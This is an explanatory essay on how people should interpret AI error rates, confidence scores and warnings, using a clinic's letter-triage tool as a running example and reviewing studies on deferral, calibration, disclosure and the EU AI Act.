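The reject rule depends on accurate scores. The same tool gives 500 recommendations a score of 90%, which implies that 10% are wrong, but 20% of them are. If a check cost 15 and an error cost 100, the tool would hold back only recommendations with an implied chance of error above 15%. It would therefore answer all 500, and its 100 errors would cost 10,000, while checking all 500 would have cost 7,500.

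Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, as though the person who receives the cases were equally good at all of them. Learning to defer removes this assumption. The developer uses records of past human decisions to estimate how likely the person is to err on each kind of case, and the system hands over a case only if the person's expected loss, plus the cost of her time, is lower than its own expected loss. If the tool has a 10% chance of error on a letter and the clinician has a 15% chance, Chow's rule with a 1% threshold would hand the letter over, but a system that has learned to defer would keep it.

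A person's past decisions may not predict what she will do once the system sends her only some of the cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) objects that research on this kind of triage ignores how people's beliefs and effort respond to the cases they receive. A clinician who knows that the tool has handled the easy letters may read the rest more carefully, or assume that most of them are urgent.

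### Which rate applies

An overall rate of 2% could be an average of 0.5% on about 9,230 routine letters and 20% on about 770 letters about rare diseases. A clinician with a threshold of 1% should accept the recommendations on routine letters and check the others.

Dividing the letters this way helps, but each letter belongs to many groups, and the tool may have a different error rate in each. Philosophers call choosing among these rates the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but the narrower the class, the less data there is. If the tool got all 12 of the clinic's letters about one disease right, its error rate on such letters could still be as high as 22%.

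The advice also fails if two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the tool errs on 20% of letters about rare diseases but on only 0.3% of letters from one family doctor who writes clearly. There may be no past letters from that doctor about rare diseases, so any estimate for such a letter has to assume how the two factors combine.

The clinician often doesn't need to settle which rate applies. If every plausible rate is on the same side of her threshold, the decision is the same. If not, she can take a weighted average. If she gives the 20% rate a weight of only 10% and the 0.3% rate the other 90%, the chance of error is about 2.3%, which is enough to justify a check.

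A language model's recommendation often has no known error rate for any class, so Vardi and Sedoc ask how widely the recommendation holds. They say it has "conditional warrant" if it is sound for the situation as described but not for every reasonable way of making the situation more specific. For example, advice to prescribe a certain drug for gout may be sound in general but wrong for a patient with kidney disease. A user can test for this by adding the details of her own case and asking again. But someone still has to decide which details matter, and Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined.

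### The argument from a low rate

People who accept an output because the system rarely errs are relying on an argument like this:

1. The system is wrong in only 2% of cases.
2. My case comes from the population on which somebody measured that rate.
3. I know nothing about my case that makes an error more or less likely than usual.
4. So the chance that this output is wrong is about 2%.
5. With that chance of error, the expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking.
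6. It makes no difference to my decision that other people use the same system.
7. So I may rely on this output without checking it.

The 2% is usually an estimate with a margin of error. If the threshold falls within that margin, there is reason to collect more data. The margin alone is not a reason to check every output, because the rule uses the expected chance of error. A more serious concern is that the rate may not hold for different patients or an updated model.

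The claim that the clinician knows nothing special about the case is often false, for instance if a detector has flagged the letter. If the clinician knows nothing relevant, a 2% chance of error follows from the first three premises.

The expected loss depends on which error the clinician risks. Suppose the tool marks 7,000 patients as routine, 20 of them wrongly, and 3,000 as urgent, 180 of them wrongly. Missing an urgent patient is a loss of 910 and an unnecessary urgent appointment is a loss of 10, so the average loss per error is still 100. Checking a recommendation is a loss of 1. A "routine" recommendation has a 0.29% chance of being wrong, about 21 times lower than the 6% chance for an "urgent" one, but its expected loss is 2.6, so the clinician should check it. An "urgent" recommendation has an expected loss of only 0.6, so she should accept it without checking.

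If a system makes the same error for all its users, they can together check too little even when each checks whenever their own expected loss exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose 50 clinics use a tool, each receives a letter of the same kind, and there is a 0.5% chance that the tool gets all 50 wrong. If an error would lose each clinic 100, its expected loss is 0.5, so no clinic has reason to pay 1 for a check. But if one clinic checked and told the others, the expected saving across all 50 would be 25. Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Two tools that are each wrong on 2% of letters would both be wrong on only 0.04% if their errors were independent. If a second clinic uses the same tool and the tool repeats its errors, both opinions are wrong on 2% of letters.

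If users report errors and the developer acts on the reports, a shared error is easier to find, because many people have a chance to notice it, and the developer can correct it for everyone at once. This is a good reason for a central body to check a sample, but it doesn't justify an individual user's assumption that somebody else has already checked.

### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

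A calibrated confidence score is also an average over a reference class, namely all the outputs that receive that score, even though it is presented as the chance of error for a single output. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

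They assume that a rational person responds consistently to confidence. If she would treat a patient as urgent at given levels of her own confidence and the tool's, she would also do so if either level were higher. The table adapts the small example in their proof to 600 letters. It shows the share of patients who are truly urgent for each combination of the clinician's initial confidence that the patient is urgent and the probability the tool reports. Each percentage describes 100 letters, and the other combinations never occur.

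| Clinician's confidence | Tool reports 40% | Tool reports 50% | Tool reports 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, since 40%, 50% and 80% of the patients in the three columns are urgent. The clinician's confidence is also informative, since 20%, 50% and 60% of the patients in the three rows are urgent. But when the tool reports 50%, she should treat the patient as urgent if her own confidence is medium and as routine if it is high, which no one would guess from the two numbers. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is right for 480 of the 600 patients, compared with 420 for the best consistent policy.

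The example is contrived, and the theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. But the cause is realistic. The clinician may have information that the tool lacks, such as what the family doctor said on the phone. The same score can therefore mean different things depending on what she already thinks.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement, human alignment. If the person's confidence and the tool's are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the true probability should be at least as high too. They prove that a consistent policy can then be optimal, and that small violations cause only small losses. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the tool separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the tool would then report 80% or 20% in each cell, and the clinician could simply follow it. But she would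 have to record her own view of every letter first, and the clinic would need enough past letters at each level of her confidence.

Their evidence from existing data is suggestive. They examined four tasks in which people saw a classifier's confidence. People outperformed the classifier in only one, recognising cities in photographs, which was also the task with the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the paper advises caution.

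*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated probability from an AI and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which 21 cards people saw. Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

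But these groups differed in the selection of cards they had seen as well as in alignment. A cleaner comparison kept the selection the same and recalibrated the AI's probabilities to fit participants' confidence. This improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong. Recalibration had removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a better method might improve guesses more.

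### When to show, withhold or automate

A designer can also choose whether to involve a person at all and, if so, whether to show her the AI's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues tested these options in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. Participants could look things up and earned more for accurate answers.

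In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But when the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

The researchers used these results to design policies, which they tested on new participants in the second stage. In the table, the AI is "confident" if the probability it gives is far enough from 50% that automation should do better than a person. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

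| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI judges confident cases, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI judges confident cases, people judge the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

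Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than having people judge them all with the AI's help. Once the AI had judged the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference, since an estimate near 50% gives a person little information. But if people have to make every decision, seeing the AI's estimates clearly helps them. A display with three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked as well as the exact probability.

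Whether to involve people at all still depends on the cost rule. The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation and took 20 seconds of human time per statement, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct judgement. That might be worthwhile for a medical claim but not for sports trivia.

People lost accuracy mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and that correcting people's tendency to underweight the AI would add only 0.1. Participants also spent less time on statements where the AI was confident, but this had little effect on their accuracy. In other settings, a confident estimate can reduce effort so much that withholding it is better.

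The results also support the objection to triage based on past decisions. A designer who knew only how people performed without the AI would have predicted 61% accuracy on the statements that the AI rated likely false, but people who saw that rating judged about 73% of them correctly.

The right policy changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, with web search. Sol was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy over Sol alone by less than half a percentage point. Having people judge every statement with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These projections assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed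 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key, so labelling problems could easily explain such a small gain.

The participants were also amateurs, and both kinds of error counted equally. An earlier study found the opposite bias in radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight rather than overrating themselves. The clinic could use the same method to find its own cut-offs, but it should not copy the 33% and 69% figures.

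### Recommendations as defaults

The discussion so far has treated a recommendation as information. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that people may also treat it as a default, which they depart from at their own risk. A doctor who wrongly overrules the algorithm may face an audit or a complaint, whereas one who wrongly follows it can point to the recommendation. People may also feel a loss more keenly when following the algorithm would have avoided it.

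In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. If an unnecessary safe action costs *c*₁ and a risky action that goes badly costs *c*₂, she should play safe when the chance of a bad outcome exceeds

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

For the clinic, the safe action is to treat the patient as urgent. If the loss is 10 for doing so unnecessarily and 910 for treating an urgent patient as routine, the clinician should treat the patient as urgent when the chance of urgency exceeds 1.1%. Now suppose the tool recommends "routine", and she expects personal trouble equivalent to a further loss of 40 if she overrules it unnecessarily. Her loss from treating a routine patient as urgent rises to 50, and her threshold rises to 5.2%. She would then mark as routine a patient she knows has a 4% chance of being urgent, although she would have marked the same patient as urgent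 without the recommendation.

Better information about error rates would not fix this, because the clinician's beliefs are already correct. The clinic could remove the penalty for reasonable disagreement. If it can't, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should less often recommend the option that people are afraid to overrule, and should output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. The clinician then knows that the case is close and is free to use her own judgement. Withholding a risk score has a similar benefit but removes information, so it is worthwhile only if the score would distort her decision more than inform it.

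This theoretical argument predicts that people will follow recommendations too much, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' participants followed the AI too little. The two are compatible because the participants saw probabilities rather than recommendations, and nobody penalised them for disagreeing with the AI. A clinician whose manager reviews every override has a reason to follow the AI that the participants lacked, even if she sees the same numbers.

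## Telling users an overall rate

The clinic can compare an error rate with its threshold only if someone tells it the rate. Developers describe errors to users in four main ways, some much more useful to a clinician than others.

| Form | What the clinic might read | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | "This tool can make mistakes." | How often, and on which letters |
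| Overall rate | "This tool is wrong on 2% of letters." | Which letters, and in which direction |
| Rates by kind of case | "It is wrong on 20% of letters about rare diseases and 0.5% of others." | Which letters within each group |
| Model card | A few pages on intended uses, test data and results | Anything the developer chose not to report |

The general notice would also be true of a tool that got 40% of letters wrong. An overall rate at least lets the clinic decide whether to check all the letters or none, and rates by kind of case let it check only the riskier ones.

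In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and report its test results separately for different groups. Erlei, Cau and colleagues note in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) that model cards vary widely in how informative and usable they are, and that developers can choose which results to include. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), a study of how people respond to machine recommendations, reported that no experiment had yet shown conclusively whether such information is useful, or to whom.

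An overall rate can mislead users if most of the data come from one kind of case. Von Felten and colleagues trained a model to distinguish the common cold, influenza and dengue fever, using invented patients of whom about 90% had dengue. The model was right on 95.0% of these patients, but a program that always answered "dengue" would have been right on about 90%. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of each disease, the model's accuracy was 73.2%. Separate rates for each disease would have shown that the model was less accurate on some diseases than on others.

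The clinic also cannot infer from the system's own rate how often people who use the system will go wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with help from a language model. When tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their ordinary sources.

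### Percentages, counts and framing

"2%" and "20 in 1,000" are the same rate, but counts make some calculations much easier. To work out the flag precision of the clinic's detector from percentages, a clinician has to combine a base rate of 2%, a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. With counts, she only has to compare 18 correct flags with 49 false alarms in every 1,000 letters.

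Researchers have proposed counts as a remedy for base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Von Felten and colleagues point out that counts still require some arithmetic. They also recommend icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the affected ones in a different colour, because earlier studies found that such arrays reduce base-rate neglect and improve judgements of medical risk.

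Counts also make it harder to leave out the unit, because a developer who writes "20 in 1,000" would normally add whether these are letters or patients. But counts can mislead people who compare two with different denominators. *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997) found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. A clinic comparing a tool that makes 20 errors in 1,000 letters with one that makes 3 in 100 should convert both to the same denominator.

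A developer can also state the 2% as an accuracy of 98%. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reviews earlier work on this choice. People rated a medical treatment as more effective when its description gave a 50% success rate instead of a 50% failure rate. Results for automated advice conflict. In a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues, people used a diagnostic aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings, but people who read either one were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than people who read no figure. They may have assumed that the AI was more than 80% accurate. If so, a figure of 99% could make people more likely to accept its recommendations.

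### Experiments on warnings

Vicente and Matute tested both kinds of wording, and a general warning, in three experiments. Participants imagined they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the right diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. In the first stage, a simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong about 10 of them, which all had the same mix of cells. In the second stage, participants classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

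The first experiment had 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The table gives participants' error rates on pictures with the mix the AI got wrong.

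| Experiment | Information | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 13.5% |
| 2 | No warning | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI in either stage | 4% | 6% |

The data do not establish the paper's conclusion that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. Late in the first stage, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group with no figure, and the "80% correct" group did not. But the difference between these two groups was not significant (*p* = 0.997). The safer reading of the first experiment is that the error figure helped somewhat and the accuracy figure may have helped too.

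The general warning had mixed results. In the second experiment it clearly reduced errors, but the effect was fairly small, accounting for about 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation. The third experiment repeated the second with an added control group, and the warning made almost no difference while people had the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people afterwards, because the unwarned group then differed significantly from people who had never had the AI and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either.

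Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one randomised trial, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

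Vicente and Matute's task was also very easy. People without the AI made few errors, so a participant who ignored the AI would have done well. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a warning makes people reject good advice, which is the main risk of warning a clinician about a tool that is right more often than she is.

The AI's real error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20%. More importantly, the AI was wrong on every picture with one mix of cells and right on all the others. A participant who knew this could have avoided all 10 errors and followed the advice on the other 50 pictures, but no group received this information. There is some evidence that it would have helped. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail improved both error detection and appropriate reliance across three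 kinds of task.

### Choosing among systems

An overall rate should be more useful for choosing a system than for judging one of its outputs. Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to an AI system from a new set of ten. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned money for right answers.

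Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and participants did not know how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label for each system. A low label always meant that the system was bad, but a high label was less informative because a third of the bad systems also had one. A real system might have a misleadingly high label if its developer tested it on data unlike the data it is used on.

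| Bad systems | Delegated decisions that went to a bad system, no labels | The same, with labels | Extra right answers in ten decisions, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 in 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 0.8 |
| 9 in 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The labels changed which systems people chose but not how often they delegated. When nine in ten systems were bad, people still delegated about a third of their decisions. This was a serious mistake, because three of the four systems with high labels were bad. Someone who picked among those four at random would have been right about 34% of the time, while the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

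Another 30 people faced nine bad systems in ten but also saw a rating of each system's training data, which showed for certain which system was good. They got about three more answers right out of ten than people with no labels. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and so earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this.

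All the labels in this experiment used one scale and came from the same kind of test. Published rates are rarely this comparable, so the benefit in a real market would probably be smaller.

### When users see the errors themselves

A user who works with a system for a few weeks has her own evidence of how often it fails. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments to test how laypeople combine such evidence with a stated accuracy. They measured how often participants changed their own predictions to match a model's, and how much participants said they trusted it. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy people then observed.

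Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added a confidence score for each prediction. The scores affected how accurate people thought the model was. But whether people followed its predictions generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy, especially once they had seen how it performed in practice.

A stated accuracy rate does not always influence people much, even before they see any errors. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to spot fake reviews with a model's help. Those who read that the model was about 87% accurate trusted its predictions about as much as those who instead saw some words of the review highlighted. Even random highlighting raised trust. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that adding guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust.

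The best-known claim about experience with algorithms is that people give up on them too quickly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

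Later work shows that people do not always stop relying on an AI that makes errors. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, trust fell modestly and reliance fell even less. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who had read no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average. Their estimate was closer to the true 16.7% than those of the groups that had read a figure (27% and 35%), but they still followed the most bad advice.

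The timing of errors may explain part of the disagreement. Vicente and Matute kept errors out of the first ten pictures because some earlier studies had found that people who see an AI fail at the start are less inclined to follow it afterwards. A clinician whose first letter is one of the tool's 200 errors may therefore distrust the tool for longer than she should.

The pattern of errors also affects how much people rely on a model, even when the overall error rate is the same. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose 60 patients with help from the dengue-heavy model and 60 with help from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. Half of each model's advice was wrong. When participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the advice 55% of the time on average with the balanced model but only 12% with the dengue-heavy one. When their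 first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the dengue-heavy one.

Some of this underreliance may have been sensible. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, so they had good reason to doubt a tool that kept suggesting it. Even so, the tool's advice roughly doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. As the session went on, people also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice on a case.

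How much a clinician should change her estimate after reading some letters herself depends on how likely her results would be at the stated rate. Suppose the stated rate is 2% and she reads 20 letters. If the rate holds for her letters, the chance of at least one error is 33%, so a single error is no reason to doubt it. The chance of three or more is only 0.7%, so three errors would be good evidence that the rate does not apply to her letters. Finding no errors at first is little reason to change her estimate, because at a 2% rate about half of all clinicians would find none in their first 34 letters.

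If the 2% came from 6 errors in 300 letters like hers, one error in her own 20 would raise the estimate only to 7 in 320, or 2.2%. If her patients differ from those in the test, her own letters should count for more, though in either case her count includes only the errors she notices.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lives, and requires developers to state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and remain aware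 of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

These articles do not set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a single measure. The clinic's supplier could declare overall accuracy, the share of urgent patients the tool detects, or both. The instructions go to the clinic, so a clinician may never read them unless her manager passes them on. Article 14 seems the hardest to satisfy in practice, because the experiments on warnings found that people can know an AI makes mistakes and still follow them. Vicente and Matute complain that current legislation does not specify what adequate human supervision consists of.

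None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The draft recommended that labelling describe a device's performance and known limitations, and included an example of a model card. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, but manufacturers seeking approval have a reason to follow it.

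A general notice may also give an organisation less legal protection than it hopes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They also note that courts have punished lawyers for filing citations invented by AI tools, and treated the filings as the lawyers' failure to check rather than as excusable errors by the tool.

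### Objections to publishing rates

Published rates become outdated as developers update models and users change what they ask, so a rate should carry a date and the version of the system, and the developer should measure it again after an update. But an old rate can still be good enough for a decision. If the clinic's threshold is 5% and a tool's published rate is 2%, the rate could more than double before the clinic should change its policy. If the threshold is 2.5%, the old rate is much riskier to use.

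A more serious problem is that suppliers can game the rate. The clinic's supplier could halve its 2% rate without improving the tool by adding 10,000 letters to the test that are so easy the tool gets them all right. It could also publish only its best result. In economic theory, withholding results should not work for long, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Every seller except the worst therefore has a reason to disclose. But Erlei and colleagues point out that real sellers often delay or bury unfavourable information, or make it too complicated to use.

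Evidence from other markets suggests that compulsory disclosure can work but needs careful design. According to the same paper, prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers towards better ones. Public report cards in healthcare changed what providers did and whom patients chose, but they also led providers to select patients by risk. A supplier that had to publish its error rate might likewise avoid clinics whose letters are hard to read. A fixed definition and an outside tester would prevent some gaming, but they would not stop a supplier from avoiding difficult clinics.

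Erlei and colleagues' experiment gives some support for publishing even a flawed rate. When bad systems did not dominate the market, accuracy labels helped people even though a third of the bad systems had high ones. But every system in the experiment had a label, and the low labels were always correct. Under a voluntary scheme, sellers of bad systems can omit their labels, so the benefit could be much smaller.

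A published rate may also reassure people too much. Vicente and Matute suggest that their participants took "80% correct" to be good enough to rely on. Blanchard and colleagues warn that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually also markets the system, and that calling a tool reliable invites people to treat its output as already checked. An accuracy of 98% would look impressive in a brochure, even to a clinic whose error threshold is 1%. A supplier could reduce this risk by also stating how many errors a clinic of a given size should expect, such as 200 wrong recommendations in 10,000.

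The clinician can learn almost nothing about the letter on her screen from an overall rate, but she still needs the rate to interpret a flag, and her manager needs it to choose a tool. Rates by kind of case would be more informative, if the supplier had tested enough letters of each kind to estimate them.

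## Telling users about a single output

A signal attached to one output should help the clinician decide which letters to read herself. It may be a confidence score, a hedge, a highlighted phrase, an out-of-distribution (OOD) warning or a refusal to answer. It works only if she relies less on recommendations that are more likely to be wrong, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

Most experiments on such signals record people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. Researchers vary the signal and compare how often people follow good and bad advice.

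### Confidence scores

People respond to confidence scores. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues) reports that participants in a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tended to trust recommendations with scores above 80% and doubt those with scores below 60%. But doubting the AI helps only if the person has a better answer. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scores in that experiment did not significantly improve people's decisions.

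Other results are more favourable. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) began with an experiment on 445 people, who received either no AI help, a prediction, or a prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues report that showing uncertainty significantly improved performance across the three experiments in this line of work. However, the researchers calibrated the scores using the right answers, which nobody has for a new letter. The results are therefore evidence that well-calibrated scores can help people, but not that a typical product's scores will.

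The format in which users see uncertainty may also affect their reliance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening study in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when the model's uncertainty was expressed as a frequency, such as "right in 8 of 10 cases". *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which frequencies helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

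Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After giving a first answer to each puzzle, participants saw a scripted AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study were right on about a quarter.

On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the result, with right answers labeled "high" and wrong answers "low". On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five they were "medium". Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the labels matched, but by only 2 points when they were reversed.

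The researchers call the matching labels "calibrated", but a tool that is calibrated in the usual sense is wrong on 20% of the outputs it scores at 80%. This experiment would class its scores on those wrong outputs as miscalibrated. The experiment compared labels that always pointed the right way with labels that always pointed the wrong way, and real scores fall somewhere between. All participants also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of the gap.

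Misleadingly low confidence often led people to reject correct advice. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the ratio of rejecting correct advice to accepting it was 0.54 when the labels matched and 6.29 when they were reversed. The ratio of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice to keeping it rose less, from 0.14 to 0.46, so people with a right answer kept it more often than not even when the AI was confident but wrong. A supplier that lowers all its scores to be cautious could therefore cause many errors.

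### Scores that are too high or too low

The errors in a real tool's scores are usually less extreme. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, each with 126 people. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People practised on 10 photographs, then classified another 30.

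In the first experiment, participants received no information about the quality of the scores. In the second, the researchers told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on the practice photographs. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from the AI's help and the study's measures of overreliance and underreliance. Each cell gives the result without the extra information, then with it.

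| Average score | Accuracy gain (points) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5, then 7.0 | 30%, then 32% | 83%, then 80% |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9, then 12.5 | 28%, then 29% | 73%, then 73% |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2, then 8.0 | 41%, then 32% | 73%, then 80% |

Without the extra information, an error of 10 points in the average score lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident.

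About three quarters of the people given the information recognised the problem. People relied less on the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so their accuracy did not significantly improve. They also trusted its predictions less, although these were as accurate as before.

The wording of the notice may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, whereas the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence score of 80% would expect it to be right 60% of the time, less often than people working alone (65.1%), when it was actually right 70% of the time. Rejecting the advice would then be a reasonable response to a misleading example, although participants had also received feedback on the AI's accuracy in practice. Everyone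 in the second experiment received both the notice and the feedback, so the experiments cannot separate their effects.

The clinic should therefore have the scores corrected instead of warning clinicians about them. In the experiments, people with accurate scores gained about 4 points more than people who knew their AI was overconfident.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued in 2022 that an accurate confidence score is not always the best one to display. According to Fregosi and colleagues, the three found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. This could happen if people give the AI's advice too little weight and an inflated score offsets that. But inflating the score also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Li, Yang and colleagues add that someone with a vested interest could manipulate scores to push users into choices that harm them. A clinic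 would find it hard to tell whether scores had been inflated to help users or to sell the product.

### Why an output is uncertain

A score could also come with a reason. Holstein and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to aleatoric uncertainty (from the data) and epistemic uncertainty (from gaps in the model's knowledge). Participants estimated the price of a house, received a price range from a simulated AI, and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

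(revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

They used the middle of the range as the AI's estimate. If someone first guesses $200,000, the middle of the range is $300,000 and she revises her guess to $250,000, the weight of advice is 0.5.

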